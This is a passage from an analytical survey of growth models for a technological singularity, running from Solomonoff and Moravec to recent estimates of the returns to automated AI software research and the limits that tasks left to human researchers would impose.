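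He was also more optimistic than most later modellers about the benefits of adding researchers. In an afterthought, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity of one person would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share ideas directly, without the limits of speech. Economists, by contrast, usually assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles output, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

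Solomonoff states the starting condition explicitly, but not the growth condition. He guessed that the hardware for one human-level machine would have cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the computer science community. At the rate of progress he assumed, all 10,000 would cost $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to infinity about 11 years later. He wrote that infinity was "a bit high", but he thought the scientific community was very likely to expand a hundredfold in that time. These prices cover only hardware, and he expected the lack of a general theory of problem solving to be the main bottleneck.

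### Moravec's search for the boundary

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how much feedback a singularity needs. He assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed V, so that V rises exponentially with knowledge W. When a constant number of people do all the research, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to V, there is a singularity.

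His most realistic case adds the two. People contribute to knowledge at a constant rate of 1, and computers at the rate V:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The machines' share of the research grows smoothly from almost nothing, so the model needs no switch from human to machine research. For a long time the curve looks like ordinary exponential growth. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people, the growth rate of V is only 10 per cent above its original value, yet the singularity is about three and a half of the original doubling times away. When computers contribute as much as people, the singularity is exactly one original doubling time away. If computer speed initially doubled every two years, computers would be doing half the research two years before the model broke down.

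The warning is this short only if every discovery multiplies the effect of all the others, an assumption Moravec called "surely too optimistic". A new technique often makes an old one obsolete, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge takes computing power too. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. To his surprise, the model still produced a singularity when V rose only exponentially with the fourth root of W. V = W² also produced one, but V = W did not. He justified V = W² by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

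In 1999 he could not locate the boundary between W and W². By 2003 he had found that any exponent above 1 is enough.

Ord also describes Moravec's result about successive generations of machines, each of which designs the next. Suppose the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, so it finishes its design work in 1/n of the time. The times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the times 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + … add up to only 1.64 times the length of the first generation, so there is a singularity. Moravec placed the boundary at a speed-up just greater than n·log n·log(log n)·…, the same sequence of logarithms that appears in the integral test.

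This is a surprisingly weak requirement. With the n² rule, the hundredth generation is only 2 per cent faster than the ninety-ninth, and the percentage gains keep shrinking towards zero. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is much stronger, because it requires each machine to improve on the last by at least a fixed proportion.

The requirement is weak because Moravec, like Solomonoff, assumes that every generation needs the same amount of design work and that only thinking takes time. If the nth generation needed n times as much work as the first, a speed-up of n² would shorten it only to 1/n of the first generation's length, and the model would no longer produce a singularity.

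Hal Finney made this kind of objection to Moravec's equations, in remarks quoted in the mailing-list post *Re: Hans Moravec*. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, given diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. The post itself criticized such exercises for trying to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

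### Kremer's population model and the historical record

One result of that economic research comes close to what Solomonoff and Moravec described. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modelled all of human history as a feedback loop between population and technology, in which better technology feeds more people and more people have more ideas.

In Sandberg's presentation, the model has two assumptions. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so every gain in technology A turns into a larger population L. And each person raises technology by a constant percentage, so dA/dt = B·L·A for some constant B. Together these imply

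dL/dt = constant × L²

The population's growth rate is therefore proportional to the population, which gives hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity in finite time, as when p = 2. Kremer tested this against population estimates going back about a million years and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population.

This is the best historical evidence that a feedback loop through research labour can produce faster-than-exponential growth over a long period. It also shows how such a loop can stop. After the population growth rate peaked in 1968, technology kept improving, but richer people did not have correspondingly more children, so Kremer's first assumption no longer held.

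AI could restore the broken link, because more efficient software means more research labour. But the second assumption is Solomonoff's premise that a population of a given size always raises technology by the same percentage, whatever has already been discovered.

The historical record may also show rare changes of regime rather than one accelerating loop. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three successive exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. A sum of exponentials fitted better than a hyperbola. On Hanson's reading, the growth rate was roughly steady within each era and jumped by about two orders of magnitude between them.

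Sandberg's survey also describes an economic model that matters for AI, in which technology depends on both earlier technology and capital, each with its own exponent. With a fixed population, a singularity occurs if the two exponents add up to more than 1. An exponent of 0.6 for each is enough, although neither feedback loop could produce even exponential growth alone. A modeller who examines the loops separately can therefore miss a singularity that they produce together.

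### A handover from people to machines

Sandberg concluded in 2010 that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that the field notably lacked models of how an intelligence explosion itself could occur. The economist Ihor Kendiukhov offered one in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), which divides the process into two stages with a sharp threshold between them.

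In the first stage, people design AI. The relative growth rate of AI's intelligence A is proportional to the intelligence of its designers, and human intelligence I is constant, so A grows exponentially. When A reaches I, AI systems take over the design work. The relative growth rate is then proportional to A itself, so dA/dt = k·A².

Kendiukhov measures A by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and sets the human level at 100 times that of 2019 computers. AI then reaches the threshold in about 10 years and infinity 2.16 years later. A tenfold error in his guess about the human level would change the first figure by only five years. He regards the total of 12 years as a lower bound.

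The length of the final stage depends heavily on the exponent. If the growth rate is the same just before and just after the handover, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.1 lengthens that stage from 2.16 years to 21.6. If the designer's intelligence matters only logarithmically, the growth rate becomes k·A·log A and there is no singularity.

Kendiukhov points out that measurements of the exponential first stage can't show which of these models is right, because each can fit that stage with a suitable choice of k. He hopes the change of regime will be gradual, with AI already slightly speeding up its own development before it reaches the human level. A forecaster could then look for the start of the new curve in the data.

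Random fluctuations might hide explosive growth. Without them, the model exploded after 25 periods. When Kendiukhov added fluctuations that grow with A², simulated runs took anywhere from 25 to 200 periods to explode, and some had not exploded when the simulation ended at 200. The fluctuations also made some explosive curves look exponential.

He presents the model's robustness to its assumptions as its main advantage, but this holds only for the threshold's date, not for what follows it. He derives the same integral test as Ord and shows that the singularity depends on passing it, but his 12-year figure simply assumes an exponent of 2.

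### Modis and the S-curve

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis rejects all of these curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off in an S shape. Its equation is dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. The factor in brackets is close to 1 when A is small and falls to zero as A approaches K.

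His criticism has some force because Kurzweil had used Modis's own data. Modis had collected 302 dates of important events from more than a dozen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and that a shorter wait for the next one means faster change. Both an exponential and a logistic curve fit the result. The logistic fits slightly better, which Modis calls a weak argument. For the gross domestic product of the United States, which Kurzweil also described as exponential, the logistic's error score was about a third of the exponential's.

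Some of the logistic's advantage in fit is automatic, because a logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential. The forecasts are a better test. Modis's exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022, while his logistic put the next one in 2033. In an update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that none of the milestones due by 2018 appeared.

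That counts against the runaway version of Kurzweil's chart, but the logistic forecast has not fully held up either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone as important as the internet, years before 2033, and now expects the next around 2050. In a May 2026 paper, Modis still concludes that the rise in technological novelty may soon begin to slow.

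Modis's curve grows exponentially with the number of milestones, not with time. Each milestone brings roughly twice as much change as the last, so the gaps between them halve and their sum is finite, as in Solomonoff's example. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, confirmed this by fitting the same milestones with a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. A list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled from entirely different sources gave 2027. Kurzweil's chart therefore implies a finite-time singularity, which his equations were designed to avoid. Korotayev, however, interprets the singularity date as the point after which change begins to slow, not as the date of an explosion.

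These fits are nearly perfect, but they may reflect how people remember history more than how it unfolded. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. If historians in any period list events at intervals of about half their distance from the present, the list will follow a hyperbola that ends near the historians' own time. Modis raises this possibility himself. Panov used independent sources, but that doesn't remove a bias they all share.

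Modis also tries to estimate how much growth remains. An S-curve departs visibly from an exponential at about 13 per cent of its ceiling, and in his examples a trend begins to affect society seriously at around 7 per cent. He infers that any trend now at this stage can grow only about 7 to 14 times further. But this assumes that the trend has already reached that part of its curve, which is uncertain even in his own population example. A logistic fit to two thousand years of data gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, more than a hundred times the ceiling he infers from the twentieth century.

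Kurzweil accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but he places the levelling-off so late that it makes no practical difference. He adds that when one technology levels off, another takes over. Modis answers that a chain of S-curves itself forms a larger S-curve. He is probably right, but the larger curve can have an enormous ceiling. Sandberg cites a physical limit of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram, one-metre object could hold.

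A ceiling does not rule out an explosion below it. Take the rule f = A²·(1 − A/K), with a ceiling of one million and a start at 1. It has no singularity, because f falls to zero at the ceiling. Yet the relative growth rate, f/A, rises about 250,000-fold before it begins to fall, and A reaches half a million within roughly one unit of time. In Modis's logistic, by contrast, this rate falls from the start. His case against an intelligence explosion therefore depends less on the ceiling than on the shape of the curve long before it, and his data provide little evidence about that shape.

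### Where each model places its threshold

| Model | Starting condition | Growth condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, growing resources | None | Missing: the acceleration comes from outside the loop |
| Kurzweil, network effect | None | Assumed, through the factor log W |
| Solomonoff | Stated: machines match the computer science community | Assumed: every doubling needs equal labour |
| Moravec | Gradual: the machines' contribution overtakes people's | Stated, as a minimum exponent or speed-up |
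| Kremer | None, since people do the research | Assumed: constant percentage gain per person |
| Kendiukhov | Stated: AI reaches the human level | Stated, but assumed in the 12-year estimate |
| Modis | None | Missing: the growth rate always falls |

Moravec and Kendiukhov came closest to a usable threshold because they worked out how strong the feedback must be, but neither measured its actual strength. Measuring it would require data on research, above all on how much more work each successive doubling of performance takes. In Solomonoff's model, whether a singularity occurs depends on whether each doubling takes more or less than twice as much work as the one before.

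## Rising difficulty of research and the condition for acceleration

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that includes both the amount of research and the rising difficulty of new discoveries. He wrote it for the productivity of a whole economy, but economists have since applied it to particular technologies, including computer hardware, farming and medicine, according to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. The equation is:

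dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ (delta) sets the general pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its effect easier to see:

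growth rate of A = δ·L^λ / A^β

If β is 0, a team of fixed size raises A by the same percentage every year, however advanced the technology is. Solomonoff and Kremer both assumed that β is 0. If β is 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain halves each time A quadruples.

For A to keep growing at a constant rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. Doubling research effort in steady growth brings two doublings of A if r is 2, but only half a doubling, a gain of about 41 per cent, if r is 0.5.

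### The growth condition for automated research

Suppose AI systems take over all research on AI software. Research labour is then compute multiplied by efficiency, L = C·A, with C fixed. Replacing L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p, with k = δ·C^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates exactly when p is above 1, meaning λ exceeds β and r exceeds 1. Compute appears only in k, so a developer with more chips progresses faster from the start but faces the same threshold.

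Progress can accelerate even as research becomes considerably harder. When λ is 1, each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. At r = 1 that factor is two, the same boundary as in Solomonoff's model. At r = 1.4, each doubling takes 64 per cent more work than the last, and progress still speeds up.

The table compares two cases that differ only in λ. Both have β = 0.5 and a first doubling of four months.

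| | r = 1.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Growth exponent p | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.11 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.1 months | 10.2 months |
| First ten doublings together | 23 months | 67 months |
| All doublings together | 31 months | no limit |

Even with r at 0.7, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in five and a half years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the early months, since the second doubling takes about four and a half months with r at 0.7 and about three and a half in the other case.

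Growth accelerates or not depending on r, but an estimate of r alone is not enough to predict a date, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. If r stays at 1.4, all the doublings take about 16 months instead of 31 when β is 1, and about 60 months when β is 0.25.

Chan and colleagues derive the same condition and point out that the step L = C·A is exact if A measures the efficiency of running AI systems. If A instead measures the efficiency of training them, a gain produces more capable researchers rather than more of them, so the derivation has to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A. They call this assumption potentially questionable. Both versions leave out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

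### Research effort in chips and the wider economy

Economists have good evidence that β is above zero in many fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms, and found that effort rose substantially while research productivity fell sharply. The eighteenfold figure that Thorstad cites comes from semiconductors. Research productivity in that field fell by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate it halves about every ten years.

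Rising research difficulty does not rule out an intelligence explosion, because r can exceed 1 even when β is above zero. Chips, for example, have a high r. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a reply to Bloom and colleagues, counts about 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips over 30 million times as dense. It finds nothing odd in the latest doubling taking many times more researchers than the first. Researcher numbers rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, so 25 doublings of density would put r at about 6.

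For the American economy as a whole, r is much lower. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, a ratio of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' central estimate is about 0.32. If AI software research had a similar r, full automation would bring a burst of progress that soon slowed down.

When Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the same data, they got an r of about 0.25, but they also found that the data barely support the equation. Productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. For estimating λ and β separately, the 67 yearly observations are about as informative as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. There may be other good reasons to think that research raises productivity,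 but these data don't give a precise estimate of r.

### Early estimates for software

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much each update improves its Elo rating. Erdil and colleagues used the known relation between a program's thinking time and its rating to calculate how much less compute Stockfish needed each year to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day on proposed changes.

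Data from 2013 to 2024 give estimates of 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.83 for r, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. If Stockfish could do its own development under these conditions, each doubling of its efficiency would take 6 per cent longer than the last. The threshold of 1 is slightly more than one standard error above the estimate of r, so the data do not exclude acceleration. The measure of effort is also imperfect, because a test uses computing time as well as a developer's idea.

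A common shortcut estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This is reliable only when both have settled into steady exponential growth. In the chess data, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests, which measures effort, grew by 23 per cent. The shortcut therefore gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

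For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the authors publishing in each field, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers. They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a deliberately broad range of possible values and narrows it to fit the data.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Central estimate of r |
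|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (planning under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 |

Fast progress and a high r do not always go together. The efficiency of linear programming took more than six years to double, yet its r may be above 1 because research effort grew slowly too. The highest figure, for logic solvers, has a particularly weak basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

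Each of these four estimates comes from updating on a single data point, and none is significantly above 1. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of this work by Epoch AI, the research group that did it, gives most weight to the chess result because its data are better. It concludes that a software-driven explosion is plausible but that there is no strong evidence for one.

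### Later estimates for AI

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, applied the same Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They again measured effort by publications listed in OpenAlex and assumed that software had improved at a constant rate. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above the threshold. The other two intervals start below it, at 0.73 and 0.38.

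Taken at face value, these numbers imply strong acceleration. Chan and colleagues averaged the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about a year and a half.

However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and explain that the data cannot separate the two exponents, though they hope the ratio is still usable. Even if it is, the estimate of a year and a half also depends on the difference between the exponents. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

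Publications are also a poor measure of the effort behind language models, because many useful ideas came from elsewhere. For example, residual connections, which pass signals around layers of a neural network, came from computer vision. Counting such outside work would probably raise the estimate of r. Ho and Whitfill think research effort has grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, and slower growth in effort for the same progress means a higher r.

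They therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and compute after 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. From OpenAI's research budget, they inferred that compute should count for about two-thirds of research effort. These figures give an r of about 0.96. Like the unreliable shortcut for chess, this calculation divides one growth rate by another, and it ignores all research outside the company. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates would fall below 1 if compute for experiments stopped growing.

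Chan and colleagues identify further errors that make estimates of r too high or too low. Software and compute improved together over the period of the data, and some software ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains with a lot of compute than with a little. Attributing the whole gain to researchers therefore overstates r. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as further training on particular skills or better use of tools, and this understates r.

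The later estimates make an r above 1 more likely than the chess result did, but they don't establish it, because correcting for known faults in the data could move r across the threshold in either direction.

### Eth and Davidson's case for acceleration

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that an explosion is plausible, though they accept that the estimates are rough. They first describe a speed-up that would happen before r matters. The compute that trains a leading AI system can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach millions within a few years. The research workforce would therefore jump once AI can do every part of AI research. They guess that the time software takes to double in efficiency would drop from about six months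 to one or two.

The jump can lead to large gains even if growth then slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that with an initial doubling time of one month and an r of 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

To judge whether progress would keep accelerating, they start with Epoch AI's estimates and add one for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. The result is another ratio of two growth rates, and it suggests an r of about 4, though they advise treating this number with great caution.

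They then adjust for progress that the estimates leave out. Gains from work after the main training run multiply with gains from better training, and they think this could raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that do not show up as efficiency could double r again. With these additions, their estimate is 1 to 4. Because compute would be fixed in a software-driven explosion, they lower this range to between 0.5 and 2.

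The upward adjustments may be too large. Eth and Davidson count the gains from work done after training but not the researchers who did it. If the number of researchers doing that work grew faster than in the rest of the field, the gains took more additional effort than Eth and Davidson allow for, and r is lower. Even with their figures, the range for r extends well below 1, and their conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" is a judgement about where r falls in that range.

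Eth and Davidson also consider how long acceleration could last. As software approaches the best that fixed hardware can support, r must fall to zero, but they see no reason to think this limit is only slightly above human ability. People vary widely in ability, and the first AI systems to automate research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be room for more efficient learning. This is a reasonable argument that an explosion would not stop at once, but it assumes that r is above 1 when the explosion starts.

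### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

A second Forethought report, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), turns this argument into a simulation. The simulation begins when AI can replace each of a company's human researchers with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed throughout. Labour and experimental compute each count for half of research effort, which reduces the effective λ from 0.6 to 0.3. With β at 0.25, r is 1.2.

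Davidson and Houlden reached this central value by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision in five steps.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Add gains made after the main training run | 4 |
| Subtract for fixed compute for experiments | 3 |
| Subtract for the lack of new, larger hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
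| Subtract for easy discoveries used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The evidence behind the steps varies a great deal. The step for more capable systems treats one doubling of training efficiency as being as useful as two doublings of the number of copies. The figure of two was chosen because small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The step for larger hardware uses a published comparison of progress in image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months when OpenAI measured it at a fixed level of performance, but every nine months by Epoch AI's method. The reduction for fixed compute, from 4 to 3, is largely a judgement.

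Because the steps mostly multiply, an error in any of them carries through to the final estimate. Without the doubling for capability, r would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden provide a check that counts only the efficiency of running AI systems and get an r of 1 to 2. That check leaves out the last three reductions in the table, which would lower r to about 0.3 to 0.6 if applied in the same proportions.

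The simulation varies r between 0.4 and 3.6, giving equal weight to equal percentage changes. About 58 per cent of this weighted range lies above 1, so the estimate of about 60 per cent that progress will accelerate follows from the choice of range.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that automation would immediately raise the pace of software progress to between 2 and 32 times its recent level, with a median of 8. They based this partly on a survey of five AI researchers and a simple calculation from the model. In the calculation, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress 2.8 times, and making each think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems may already have made the easiest discoveries.

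The most speculative input is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. The first fully automated system is assumed to take about 10^28 operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore improve efficiency by a factor of 10^2 to 10^6, allowing for error.

They then guess how much better than a human a system could learn. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps a billion pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer per connection than AI developers would use. Better teaching material and freedom from the brain's physical constraints would add further gains. The possible gains they list add up to between 4 and 14 powers of ten, but they lower the top figure to 10 because some may overlap. The total distance is 6 to 16 powers of ten. The largest measured gain they cite is a 100-fold improvement over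 three years in the efficiency of training a system like GPT-2, an early language model.

In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. Acceleration is weak even before then. With the median inputs, the second doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the first.

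Davidson and Houlden drew inputs at random from these ranges many times and found a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress ten years into one. They assume that software and compute each produced half of recent AI progress, so software must improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of overall progress in one year.

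We can infer little about the growth condition from these two headline results. If software progress jumped to its new speed and stayed there, without accelerating or reaching a limit, the range for the immediate speed-up alone would give a 60 per cent chance of at least a sixfold jump and a 17 per cent chance of the twentyfold jump needed for ten years of progress. The full simulation gives similar figures, 57 and 18 per cent, because the runs in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows down roughly cancel out.

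Acceleration affects shorter bursts more. In the simulation, three years of progress fit into four months or less in 41 per cent of runs, compared with 21 per cent at constant speed. Ten years fit into four months in 12 per cent of runs, although no constant speed in the assumed range is fast enough for that.

Davidson and Houlden describe their results as "significantly influenced by guesswork and subjective judgement" and have little confidence in the exact numbers. They are more confident that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be ten times as fast. They think progress thirty times as fast would require a radically new approach to AI.

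## Research tasks that AI cannot do and fields short of data

Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI can already replace every human researcher at a company. Until then, people do some of the work, and extra AI labour may achieve little if it speeds up only the rest.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, modelled research as a large set of tasks, each done either by people or by machines. The results depend mainly on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. If σ is above 1, a great deal of one task can make up for too little of another. Aghion and colleagues consider a σ below 1 more natural, because otherwise research could proceed without people even with no further automation. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, and the slowest ones limit research as a whole.

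Suppose a project needs five months of programming and five months of deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI does the programming instantly, the project takes five months instead of ten. If the programmers then join the remaining work and halve its length, the project takes two and a half months. Research is then four times as fast, but further improvements in AI programming would not make it any faster.

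This example corresponds to a σ of 0.5. In general, if machines can do a share α of the tasks and L is the number of human researchers, research output cannot exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

however much machine labour is available. The table shows how many times this ceiling exceeds what people could do alone.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
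| 90% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

The model assumes that every researcher can switch to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, so the larger numbers are optimistic.

If automation stops at some share below 100 per cent, the ceiling rises only once. Research speeds up, but growth later returns to its old long-run rate because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the ceiling keeps rising. With σ at 0.5 and a tenth of the remaining tasks automated each year, a fixed number of researchers can produce 23 per cent more research every year. That supports steady exponential progress but not an explosion. When σ is below 1, the model by Aghion and colleagues produces a singularity only if machines do every task and discoveries do not become too much harder.

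They also give an example of a singularity without full automation, in which σ is exactly 1. Machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and growth becomes infinite if better technology raises output strongly enough. But this economy keeps investing output in more machines, so the example doesn't show that software could cause a singularity with a fixed stock of chips.

The economist William Baumol described a similar effect in whole economies. Activities that improve quickly become cheap, so those that are hard to improve account for a growing share of total cost. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War without accelerating economic growth.

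### Capability and efficiency

Aghion and colleagues' model takes the pace of automation as given. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research group GovAI, makes that pace depend on AI progress. Software progress can then automate research faster and faster, and an explosion becomes possible even though people always do some of the tasks.

His starting point is a weakness in Jones's equation, which counts research labour as a single quantity. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Both depend on the level of AI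 technology, A:

share of tasks left to people = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c·A^η

When A rises by 1 per cent, the share left to people shrinks by about μ per cent and efficiency rises by about η per cent. The number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

Research output now has two ceilings. One is the ceiling set by the tasks left to people, which grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). The other is the total supply of labour, human and artificial, which eventually grows in proportion to A^η. In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the lower of them. Putting each into Jones's equation gives two versions of the returns to research:

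r_E = λη/β (efficiency returns)

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) (capability returns)

Progress accelerates if both are above 1. The exponents λ and β again stand for duplicated effort and the rising difficulty of ideas.

For example, let σ be 0.61, λ/β be 0.8 and η be 1.5. The efficiency returns are then 1.2, which is enough. The table shows what happens when A rises tenfold, for two values of μ.

| | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.6 |
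|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks left to people | falls by half | falls by three-quarters |
| Ceiling set by those tasks | rises 6-fold | rises 35-fold |
| AI labour from the same compute | rises 32-fold | rises 32-fold |
| Research needed to keep the growth rate constant | rises 18-fold | rises 18-fold |
| Capability returns, r_C | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Long-run result | growth slows | growth accelerates |

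When μ is 0.3, AI labour is plentiful but people cannot do their share of the work fast enough, so making AI cheaper to run would not help. When μ is 0.6, both ceilings rise faster than the amount of research needed.

Rapid progress in capability is not enough by itself either. If AI learns to do more tasks but the same chips cannot run more copies of it, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more work. Better efficiency adds AI researchers, just as population growth adds human researchers in models of human research.

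If AI eventually did every task, people would no longer limit progress, and the only remaining condition would be the familiar one on efficiency, that r must exceed 1. Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an explosion in this model.

### What recent data imply

To estimate the two returns, Tadepalli assumes that AI technology and research effort have both grown steadily in recent years. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. He estimates from staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022 that research labour has grown at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold annually. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the first. The last column shows the efficiency returns that each estimate would imply alone.

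| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Implied r_E |
|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Only those gains in training language models that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

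The combined figure is 0.92 a year, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The first estimate measures the cost of running AI, which is the quantity used in the model, but it comes from a few open models over about a year and a half. The other estimates measure the cost of training.

Estimating the capability returns requires knowing how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which nobody has recorded directly. Tadepalli infers it from work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes in half its attempts. The longest horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. He estimates from the time people took on METR's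 tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. With a σ of 0.61, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

This estimate is uncertain. The 60 per cent figure depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of them 18.5 hours. Fitting the same data from one hour upwards implies that each doubling automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work. The value of σ comes from a model of the whole economy, because nobody has measured it for research tasks. Either the lower automation figure or a σ of zero alone reduces the capability returns to about 1.4, and both together reduce them to about 0.5.

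METR's tasks also have a clear scope, are scored automatically and require little outside context. Choosing a research direction differs in all three respects, so people may have to keep doing such work long after the time horizon suggests that AI could do it.

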